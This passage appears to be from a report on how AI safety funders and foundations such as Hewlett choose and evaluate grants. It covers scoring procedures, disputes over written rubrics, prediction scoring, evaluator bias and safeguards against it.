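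At the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, one fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could then add their scores. The fund approved applications whose average score exceeded a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some years and later rose to 2.9. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes much the same system at a related fund for AI risk, where the other managers read the lead investigator's assessment before they score. That assessment probably influences their scores, so four similar scores may be little more informative than one. A second manager could provide an independent score with almost no extra work by scoring the application before reading the assessment.

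The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* argues against passing the name to a new team, because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people and a new team would not yet have earned it. Teles and Schmitt would agree. The old managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, and the rest will help start a successor. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes that successor as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", much as Teles and Schmitt recommended.

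#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and uses the most elaborate procedure. Each evaluator, called a recommender, states how valuable the first dollar to an organisation would be and how quickly that value falls as the organisation receives more. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar to group B at 6, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. If there is $400,000 to spend, A gets the first $200,000, after which its next dollar is also worth 6. The two groups then split the remaining $200,000 equally, so A gets $300,000 in total and B gets $100,000.

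Recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their figures. Tallinn says how much he wants to defer to each recommender, software simulates the results, and he can make final changes. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders took part in 2025, with six on the main panel, three on a freedom panel and three on a fairness panel. A simulated thirteenth recommender used the average of everyone's figures.

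The fund published each panel's recommendations, which is unusual. The recommendations show how much the choice of judges matters, and the table gives a few examples.

| Organisation | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI risk) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
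| Centre for the Governance of AI (policy research) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI (technical research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| METR (tests of AI models) | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 had money from only one of the three panels, and nine had money from all three. A panel that recommended nothing for an organisation may not have had a low opinion of it, since the panels had different purposes and a recommender may have expected others to cover the organisation's needs. Even so, an applicant's result must have depended heavily on who was judging and on how far Tallinn deferred to them. The three people on the freedom panel recommended $13.99 million, which was well above the expected $2 million to $4 million and nearly as much as the six on the main panel recommended.

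The figures also suggest that a funder can choose between averaging opinions and letting one panel fund what it favours. FAR AI got most of its money from the simulated average, as might happen with an organisation that many people rate fairly highly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nearly all of its money from one enthusiastic panel. A funder who expects most grants to fail has good reason to let a single panel back an unpopular idea, although that panel may be wrong.

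The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three panels, with the same numbers of recommenders, for its main round in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that, apart from an added round of preliminary evaluation, the core process has not changed since he first took part in 2021, though recommenders now have better tools, including AI. The fund changes its recommenders each round, which gives rejected applicants a chance with fresh judges, but recommenders who do not return have less reason to find out how their choices turned out.

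A new platform uses the same process for several donors at once. Its launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, says that the first round will distribute about $20 million and that evaluators receive 2 per cent of what they recommend. An evaluator who recommends a $500,000 grant would earn $10,000, while one who finds a good reason to reject it would earn nothing. Funders can stop deferring to evaluators who recommend poor projects, but only if they can identify those projects.

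#### Longview's predictions

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said on its website in 2025 that its recommendations include numerical predictions of key outcomes. Written predictions are the most promising of these practices because someone can later compare them with what happened, but outsiders cannot do this for Longview's predictions. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025. It sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, so that it can support confidential or riskier projects. It publishes an annual report on a smaller public fund, which raised $1.5 million that year and made six grants.

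### Looking back at past grants

All these procedures help a funder choose grants, but none shows whether the choices were good. A panel could score every application carefully and consistently and still back work that made no difference.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a review that compares a complete set of past grants, including the failures, with what it had expected of them. The closest published evidence is general assessments by the people responsible. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair gave a best guess that it had been "pretty (positively) impactful" and that a number of its grants had been great. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues that the fund filled gaps left by other funders, but states that it is not a cost-effectiveness analysis.

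Funders also cite individual successes. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has pointed to a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that grew into MATS, the research mentorship programme. A funder that makes hundreds of small grants will have some successes even if its choices were no better than chance, so these examples need to come with the number of similar grants that failed.

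Grantmakers' published reasons can help others check their judgment. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants worth over $1 million. One gave $200,000 to Apart Research to measure how readily AI models manipulate people, so that the European Union's AI Office would have the results before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Because the grant had a deadline, anyone could now ask whether the office received the results in time and used them. Founders Pledge did not say how likely it thought this was or what would count as failure, so it could describe almost any result as progress.

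Some funders reward good judgment with larger grantmaking budgets. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recommends giving budgets to people with specialist knowledge and increasing the budgets of those who make good grants. The success of this approach depends on how well the organisers can identify good grants. If they judge by whether they would have made the same grant, they will give more money to people who agree with them.

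The Long-Term Future Fund's records could support a better test. An application that averaged 2.7 would have received money under the earlier threshold but not the later one. Someone could trace applicants from both periods who scored between 2.5 and 2.9 and compare what they went on to do. Funding conditions changed between the periods, so the comparison would be rough, but it would include people the fund turned down.

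### The dispute over written scoring rules

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe publicly accused AI safety funders of giving out money by instinct. He had run the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money and stopped work. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to support the group, so he had a strong interest in the question, though his criticism may still be right.

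Green-Lowe complained mainly about how little the funders explained their refusals. Open Philanthropy told him that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear its especially high bar for lobbying organisations, and that it had doubts about the group's political skill. It gave no scores and did not say where the bar was. Other refusals came with less explanation. He could not tell how many meetings with officials, edits to bills or mentions in the press the funders had expected for about $2 million, or whether they cared about such things at all.

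He had helped to run competitions for homelessness funding that awarded points for measurable results under written rules. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the totals. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar rules but be free to overrule the scores if they explained why in writing.

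Green-Lowe also thought the funders could not learn from experience, because they cannot see whether the risk of a catastrophe is falling in the way a malaria charity can see cases falling. By his count, hardly anyone choosing AI safety grants had worked outside effective altruism's own charities, and no one had made grants at a traditional foundation. Since then, EA Funds has hired a director from Innovations for Poverty Action, which is known for randomised trials. The hire adds experience of evaluation, but not of grantmaking at a traditional foundation.

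#### Would grantees game the targets?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocates would exploit explicit targets. If a funder rewarded meetings with Congress, groups would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that inspections work well enough in other fields. Restaurant owners know what inspectors will check, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the floors and throw out expired food. A shelter that tries to raise its count of people sleeping in proper beds has to provide more beds.

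But these examples work because the inspector measures something close to what matters. An advocate working toward a target number of meetings will hold meetings that may have no effect on any law. Scoring the meetings' quality helps, but judging which ones were good requires the political judgment that the points were supposed to replace. Green-Lowe's experience comes from services, where Teles and Schmitt agree that such tools work.

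The objection still does not justify having no rules. A funder worried about gaming could score applications internally and keep the exact weights private. It could also publish criteria without numerical targets, as the Cooperative AI Foundation does in its *Assessment Criteria*. One criterion is how likely it is that very similar work would soon happen without the grant. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had told Green-Lowe that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, but the Cooperative AI Foundation is a counterexample. The foundation also decided in 2025 to send reviewers' comments to the strongest applicants and let them reply before the decision, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. Applicants can then correct factual mistakes before they affect the decision.

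#### Are cost-effectiveness estimates worth making?

Another grantmaker once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they avert, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100. He later changed his mind because he came to think correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses.

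Green-Lowe thought that even a rough estimate would be better than none, and that a funder who couldn't guess the right order of magnitude shouldn't be choosing between projects. Whether he is right depends on how large the uncertainty is compared with the differences between grants. If one project seems 100 times better than another and each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the comparison is useful. If each could be off by a factor of 1,000, the ranking is mostly noise, and expressing it in numbers may make it seem more reliable than it is. In that case, an estimate is more useful for showing which assumption affects the result most, such as the chance that Congress will pass any AI law at all.

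#### Would a rubric correct a shared outlook?

Green-Lowe suspected that the funders favoured research because most of them had been researchers. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate on their grantmaking teams. If he is right, a scoring rubric written by the same people would probably not help much. They might give 40 points for analytical quality and 10 for political skill, and reviewers would then apply their preference for research more consistently.

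A rubric, however, would make the preference visible. Green-Lowe criticised one foundation's rules for giving applicants five times as many points for having disabled people in their leadership as for explaining why their project was needed. He could do so only because the foundation had published the points. An outsider cannot criticise a holistic judgment in this way, since no one knows how much weight each criterion received. Writing down the weights also makes it harder for a grantmaker to change them, perhaps without noticing, when a friend applies.

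A funder would have to include people with different backgrounds to correct the outlook itself. Green-Lowe recommended hiring experienced advocates and grantmakers from traditional foundations. Former congressional staff would bring biases too, such as too much faith in lobbying, but their mistakes would be less likely to match the researchers'.

#### Would scoring past predictions help?

A funder can also record what it expects from each grant and check those predictions later. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

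Suppose seven of ten grantees reach their main milestone. A grantmaker who gave each of them a 70 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A colleague gave 90 per cent to six grantees, all of whom succeeded, and 30 per cent to the other four, one of whom succeeded. The colleague would score 0.08. Both had a fair idea of the overall success rate, but the colleague was better at telling which grantees would succeed. Over enough grants, a funder could use such scores to learn whose judgment to trust, which neither a rubric nor long experience can establish alone. The scores could also reveal a shared outlook, if the whole panel kept overrating the same kind of project.

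However, a serious weakness of prediction scores is that a grantmaker can score well by predicting easy milestones, such as whether a fellowship will fill its places, while being wrong about whether the fellowship reduces any risk. If the funder predicts only what will happen with its money, the scores also provide no evidence about what would have happened without it.

Rejected applications can fill part of that gap. Before announcing a decision, the funder could estimate how likely each project is to go ahead without its support. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance for each of 40 projects it then rejects, it should expect about 12 to proceed. If 24 do, it has probably been overstating how much its grants matter, because many of the projects it funds would have found other money too.

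Open Philanthropy could have made a prediction of this kind about the Center for AI Policy. Judging that a group has little counterfactual impact implies that, if it closes, other people will do most of its useful work or little will be lost without it. The Center has closed, so an evaluator could now ask the congressional offices it worked with whether they found the same help elsewhere and whether they missed it.

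## What keeps an evaluation from confirming its sponsor's beliefs

When a large programme ends, the foundation behind it often hires an outside firm to judge it. The firm did not choose the grants, so it has less reason than a grantmaker to defend them. But the foundation still chooses the firm and may influence whom it interviews and what it asks.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative shows how much these choices matter. From 2014 to 2023, Hewlett spent $163.6 million building a field of experts in cyber policy, which it defined broadly to include computer security, encryption, surveillance and privacy. Governments and companies already spent heavily on security, but few people understood both the technology and the policy. Hewlett made 344 grants, including $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and the University of California,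 Berkeley.

### Creating a wave or riding one

Hewlett commissioned the consulting firm Informing Change to write the main evaluation of the whole programme, the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). The evaluators read internal memos, earlier studies and survey data, and interviewed Hewlett's staff, a sample of its grantees, consultants who had supported the programme, and other funders. In their summary they also quote several unnamed "field experts", without saying whether or how these people were connected to Hewlett.

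The evaluators concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014, and that the evidence "strongly supports most grantees' assessment" that Hewlett had had significant effects on it. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started programmes. They were less sure about other results. Interviewees gave mixed answers on whether policymakers understood cyber issues any better, and the think tanks Hewlett supported might not have enough money to last.

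Only one of these doubts has much to do with whether Hewlett caused the field to grow. Some interviewees thought Hewlett's large early grants might have discouraged other funders, who may have assumed the field didn't need their money. If so, some of the growth would have happened without Hewlett, and its effect was smaller than its spending suggests.

In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation's own staff asked whether its grants had generated a surge of interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from one that had other causes. They answered that the grants had done both.

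That is probably true, but it would be true whether Hewlett had caused 5 per cent of the growth or 95 per cent. It is also hard to reconcile with the staff's claim that the initiative was "indispensable", since a wave with other causes would presumably have produced some kind of field anyway. The staff admitted that this claim was hard to prove and cited Informing Change in support, but they used stronger words than the evaluators, who had reported that grantees saw "significant impacts", while the staff described a "unique and critical role".

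Television coverage provides independent evidence of a wave of interest in cyber issues. The GDELT Project's *TV News Mentions Of Cyber Accelerated Since December 2014 But Not Soaring* shows that mentions of cyber topics on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News surged in December 2014 and stayed above their earlier level for most of the next decade. Hewlett had only just started making grants, so its grants can hardly have caused the surge.

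One grantee told Informing Change that without Hewlett "we wouldn't have started in the field". This is plausible for a single organisation, but it does not show that the field would have been smaller without Hewlett, because the same public interest might have drawn in another organisation.

Universities offered a better way to separate the two explanations. Suppose enrolment in cyber courses rose from 200 to 500 at the universities Hewlett funded, and from 200 to 400 at similar universities it did not fund. About 200 of the 300 extra students would probably have enrolled anyway. The comparison could understate Hewlett's effect if the unfunded universities had copied the funded ones, but it would still give a rough estimate of how much enrolment would have grown without Hewlett. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Covering Cyber*, Hewlett commissioned a study of cyber degrees from a grantee,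 Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and all 17 degree programmes in the study were at grantees. The study could therefore help universities learn from one another, but it could not show what Hewlett had added.

### Two studies that could have disappointed the foundation

The Hewlett Foundation had received a much more critical report seven years earlier. It commissioned *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) from the strategy consultants Camber Collective midway through what was then a five-year programme. The consultants interviewed more than 30 people, about half of whom were not grantees, and promised them complete confidentiality. They asked what Hewlett had tried that had not worked, which of its assumptions were wrong, and whether it had accidentally done any damage.

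Many of the answers were harsh. The three big university grants made up about 70 per cent of the money Hewlett had approved, but more than half of the interviewees, including many academics, doubted that universities would study questions that mattered to policy, talk to policymakers, or work fast enough to influence a decision. Every former policymaker interviewed had deep reservations about most academic work on the subject. Interviewees had a higher opinion of a Harvard group whose report, *Don't Panic*, had cost Hewlett at most about $500,000, though several prominent people in the field had never heard of it.

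The consultants thought it was too early for a final judgment on the universities. They also heard that the field had become better connected over the previous two or three years as cyber issues rose in importance, which is further evidence of a broader trend.

Hewlett still had some influence over what the evaluators heard. Its programme officer, Eli Sugarman, helped draw up an early list of interviewees, and the interview guide named the foundation. Several grantees then praised Sugarman as a master networker. He may well have been one, but grantees had reason to be polite about the man who managed their grants. The criticism is more informative than the praise because people offered it despite that pressure to be polite.

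In 2023, Informing Change reported much more favorably on the university grants, which interviewees credited with new courses and more graduates. Both reports could be right, since universities need years to train people. But higher enrolment does not address the complaint that policymakers found academic research useless, and Informing Change does not list policymakers among its interviewees.

The other study that could have produced unfavorable findings for Hewlett used news archives instead of interviews. Hewlett wanted better reporting on cyber policy and supported training for journalists, so it commissioned scholars at George Washington University to track media coverage. Sean Aday, who wrote the study of coverage from 2014 to 2017, told the foundation that cyber stories had become more common, but that most described an event, such as a hack, and few examined what governments or companies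 could do. Newspapers ran markedly more policy stories in the first half of 2017, but broadcasters did not. The foundation notes that the scholars later extended the series to March 2023.

Gratitude could not affect these counts, and a fall in policy reporting would have been awkward for Hewlett, but a rise would have been only weak evidence in its favour. The increase in 2017 followed a presidential election in which Russian interference was a major story, and newspapers would probably have covered the subject in more depth without a foundation's help. To learn what the training achieved, an evaluator would need to compare the work of reporters who took it with that of similar reporters who did not.

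### How evaluators come to agree with their sponsors

Advocacy evaluators usually study one parliament, one ministry or one small field, which gives them too few cases for statistical analysis. *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) examines the biases that arise in such studies among both respondents and evaluators.

Two of these biases favour the sponsor directly. White writes in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?* that people more readily credit a change to someone's actions than to underlying circumstances, so they tend to overstate what a programme did. People also take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. White's example is the World Bank's loans to countries that agreed to reform their economies. When an economy did well, the Bank's assessments credited the reforms, and when it did badly, they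 blamed the government for not reforming properly, so no outcome could count as evidence that the reforms had failed.

Asking only people who benefited can make such errors more likely. In their review for the Dutch foreign ministry, Waddington and colleagues found few evaluations that clearly consulted anyone outside the programme. Only three of the 36 reports included a map of the people and groups with an interest in the issue. Journalists, trade unionists and religious leaders may know a good deal about why a policy changed, and they have less reason to credit the programme.

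Informants may also be too positive because they hope for more money. One of the Dutch evaluation teams warned that this might be true of its interviewees. By 2023, Hewlett was about to stop funding cyber policy, so its grantees in that field had less to gain from flattery than most. But a foundation that leaves one field may still support the same organisations in another. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the main think tanks in the Cyber Initiative, had earlier been a leading grantee in Hewlett's nuclear programme.

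The evaluator often depends on the sponsor too. *Things you Wanted to Know about Bias in Evaluations* (2016) argues that incentives lead professional evaluators towards false positives even in statistical studies, and that bias is likely for similar reasons in studies based on interviews. Camber was evaluating Hewlett's programme while helping to refine its strategy. It was still frank, but a firm that expects to help improve a programme has a reason to find faults in it and much less reason to conclude that it should close.

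Large programmes make it easy to count only successes. If 95 per cent of Hewlett's 344 cyber grants had achieved nothing, there would still have been about 17 successes to report. Informing Change's full report includes a selection of grantees' successes. Such examples can help explain how a grant succeeded, but they don't show what share of grants succeed.

Changing the criteria afterwards can also let an evaluation confirm its sponsor's beliefs. If an evaluator can choose among five unrelated measures, each with a 20 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 67 per cent. The Cyber Initiative's early goal of attracting other funders left less room for choice. Camber found in 2016 that other funders were slow to appear, and Informing Change was still unsure in 2023 whether the think tanks could manage without Hewlett. These findings had little effect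 on the overall verdict, and Hewlett's staff wrote that what the field had built would "persist and thrive" after the foundation left.

Bias is hardest to notice when the sponsor, the evaluator and the informants all share it. The people Informing Change interviewed mostly worked in cyber policy or paid for it, so they were likely to favour a larger field. The evaluators judged the field by its courses, experts and connections, which were Hewlett's stated aims, and not by whether anyone's data had become safer. Outsiders can sometimes expose a shared belief. Many in the field admired MIT's report *Keys Under Doormats*, but people on the political right told Camber that conservative policymakers suspected its authors of bias, so it had hardly reached them. The same problem can arise in AI safety, because many of its funders, programme staff and evaluators come from effective altruism.

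### What reviews of advocacy evaluations found

Two large reviews suggest that evaluators seldom overcome these problems. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) examined 56 impact evaluations for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds research on development programmes. All 56 concerned efforts to change how individuals or groups behave, and none tested an attempt to change policy.

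The review therefore found nothing about how well policy advocacy works. Naeve and her co-authors identified features that successful behaviour campaigns shared, such as who delivered the message and whether it came with an incentive, but a campaign to change a law may work quite differently. They advise evaluators to test the most important links in a theory of change separately, with rigorous methods where possible. They suggest process tracing for the programme as a whole.

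The Dutch reviewers looked more closely at quality. They scored each of the 36 reports against the foreign ministry's criteria and calculated the average share of the possible points:

| Criterion | Main advocacy fund (28 reports) | Sexual and reproductive health (8 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results against different sources | 71% | 71% |
| Choosing and justifying the sample | 30% | 50% |
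| Dealing with bias | 17% | 14% |
| All criteria together | 39% | 45% |

They had high confidence in only two of the reports, medium confidence in 19 and low confidence in 15.

The gap between the first and third rows matters because many of the evaluators treated using several sources as protection against bias. Several sources offer little protection if a grantee's director, partners and annual report all give the most favourable account of the programme.

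The scores may be somewhat unfair. Several evaluators told the reviewers they had tried to reduce bias but had not described these efforts in their reports. The ministry also updated its criteria after the evaluators had designed their studies.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

#### Concealing the funder and the programme

An interviewer can make flattery harder by not revealing which programme the interview is about, as in the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), which researchers at the University of Bath developed. An analyst who knows the programme then sorts people's explanations for changes in their lives or work by whether they name the programme, describe a change that fits its theory of change without naming it, or give unrelated causes. The verdict can be favourable only if people mention the programme, or something very like its expected effects, without being prompted.

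The evidence that hiding the sponsor's identity helps is mostly indirect. Open Philanthropy ranked more than ten places higher in its own career survey when respondents saw its name on a list. In one of the Dutch evaluations, the team described its interviews as "double blind" because neither the researcher nor the interviewees knew who the client was. Waddington and his co-authors point out that this does not hide who took part in the programme, so it is weaker than it sounds. Another team added a form of theatre to its focus groups, reasoning that people are less used to adjusting their gestures than their words to please others, though it is hard to see how an evaluator could check what a gesture means.

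Concealment would probably work best at the edge of the AI safety field, where people are less likely to guess who is asking. An evaluator could ask 100 machine-learning researchers what had most changed their choice of projects over the past three years, without mentioning safety, and count how many named a fellowship or course. The method can miss influences that people never noticed, such as the foundation that paid for a workshop, so not mentioning a funder is weaker evidence of no influence than not mentioning a programme they attended.

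#### Finding informants with no stake

Camber's interviews are good evidence for this safeguard, because the most damaging comments about academic research came from former policymakers, whom the research was supposed to help. An AI safety funder could similarly ask officials which outside advice they used, or ask employers about graduates they decided not to hire.

But outsiders can have their own interests. Camber attributed some complaints about the $15 million grants to jealousy and some criticism of the field's best-known experts to sour grapes.

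#### Fixing the criteria for failure beforehand

Hewlett's study of news coverage came fairly close to this, because the scholars followed the same subject for years and could not replace it with a more flattering one. A threshold would have strengthened the test. For instance, Hewlett could have decided in 2014 to stop funding journalists' training if fewer than one in five cyber stories dealt with policy by 2020.

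The Dutch reviewers recommend looking for every promised outcome, which makes failures visible, but the evaluator still has to decide how many failures are too many. Setting that limit before collecting the data prevents the evaluator from adjusting it to suit the results.

#### Using a comparison group

Three of the eight Dutch health evaluations used a comparison group. None of the 28 evaluations in the main advocacy fund did. This is understandable for changes in national policy, since a country has only one parliament. But many of the programmes evaluated also trained campaigners, and the reviewers thought there might have been enough organisations or staff to compare those who received training with those who did not. They also suggested testing what staff know before and after the programme instead of asking them whether they have learned anything.

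The same division applies to AI safety. A fellowship can compare its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, but a funder that wants to know whether graduates changed a law will have to rely on process tracing or a similar method.

#### Commissioning the evaluation independently

An evaluation's independence depends less on whether the evaluator is an outsider than on who chooses the evaluator, who can change the draft, and what each of them would lose from a bad result. All 32 of the Dutch programmes had an outside evaluator, yet their reports described few failures.

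The Dutch review itself is a good model. The foreign ministry's evaluation department commissioned it, not the charities that ran the programmes. The department could comment on drafts but had no part in the analysis. Charities and evaluators had at least 20 working days to challenge their preliminary scores, so they could correct mistakes but not control the conclusions. The reviewers then questioned the reported results of the ministry's own spending.

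A sponsor can pay for an evaluation and still get an unfavourable report. Hewlett paid for Camber's criticism, and MacArthur paid the evaluators who found no clear path to its nuclear goals. Both foundations were deciding what to do next, so they had a use for bad news. A foundation has less use for it after deciding to close a programme, as Hewlett had by 2023.

Most AI safety funders are too small to have a separate evaluation department. Two of them could commission evaluations of each other's grants, although each would have to resist going easy on the other in the hope of getting the same treatment.

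#### Publishing bad results

*Evaluation Principles and Practices* (Twersky, Arbreton and Trivedi, 2019), a guide for Hewlett's staff, includes public sharing of findings among the foundation's seven principles. Hewlett followed this principle when it published Camber's report, even though the report criticized the foundation's largest cyber grants.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every evaluation is sound. Suppose a funder commissions ten evaluations, five turn out favourable, and it publishes those five and one of the others. Readers will see five favourable reports out of six, when the full set had five out of ten. A funder can prevent this by announcing each evaluation when it commissions it, so that outsiders notice if a report never appears.

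Informants may be more guarded when they expect publication. Camber dealt with this by publishing what interviewees said without identifying them. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small field, where colleagues may recognise one another's opinions.

### The methods and practices compared

The table shows which of these safeguards are used in the four methods from philanthropy, followed by three AI safety practices. "Partly" means that evaluators have used a weaker form of the safeguard, or have used it only in some cases.

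| Method or practice | Conceals funder or programme | Informants with no stake | Failure criteria set first | Comparison group | Independent commissioning | Publishes bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | Partly: Levine advises asking about the change before naming the organisation | Partly: Patton interviewed the opposing attorney, but few Dutch teams consulted outsiders | Partly: step 1 includes agreeing what evidence would convince the funder | No: it tests rival explanations instead | Rarely: Hewlett commissioned the study of its own grantee, MFAN | Partly: one team reported that EU debates had no wider effect, but Patton's report stayed confidential |
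| Outcome harvesting | No: the sample form names the organisation | Partly: outsiders check claims, but grantees may recommend them | No: it starts from changes, not from a plan | No: none of the six steps includes one | Partly: an external evaluator may run the checks, but staff run them in routine monitoring | Rarely: the Ford brief gives no count of rejected claims for its largest harvests |
| Theory-of-change milestones | Partly: public records need no concealment, but interviews do | Partly: about three in ten of MacArthur's interviews were with officials or outside experts | Partly: MacArthur set dates, but not how stable the nuclear regime had to be | No: MacArthur's data on Congress might have allowed one | No: MacArthur and Hewlett commissioned their own evaluations | Yes: MacArthur published the finding that it had no clear path to its goal |
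| Expert panels and trained judgment | Partly: bellwethers do not know the issue at first | Partly: Packard's bellwethers were not grantees, but advocates rate policymakers | Rarely: Teles and Schmitt prefer judgment to fixed measures | No: Packard's interviews compared two years, not two states | No: Packard evaluated its own programme | Rarely: Teles and Schmitt cite funders whose judgment succeeded, not those whose judgment failed |
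| AI safety career surveys | No: respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking | No: many respondents could hope for its grants | No: it published no level that would count as failure | No: people who left or never entered are missing | No: the funder ran both surveys | Partly: it reported its own fall in rank, but only the top ten scores |
| AI safety programme counts | Partly: public career records need no concealment, but alumni surveys do | Partly: BlueDot and Arb checked public records | No: none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had done so | No: none of the 17 had published one | Rarely: AI Safety Camp paid Arb, whose directors were alumni | Partly: ARENA reported that all six confirmed jobs came before its course |
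| AI safety grantmakers' scoring | Not applicable: reviewers score plans, not memories | Partly: the Survival and Flourishing Fund rotates its judges, but Lightcone Commons pays them a share of what they recommend | Partly: Longview makes numerical predictions that outsiders cannot check | No: no fund has published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected | No: funders have reviewed their own choices | No: no funder appears to have published a review of all its past grants, failures included |
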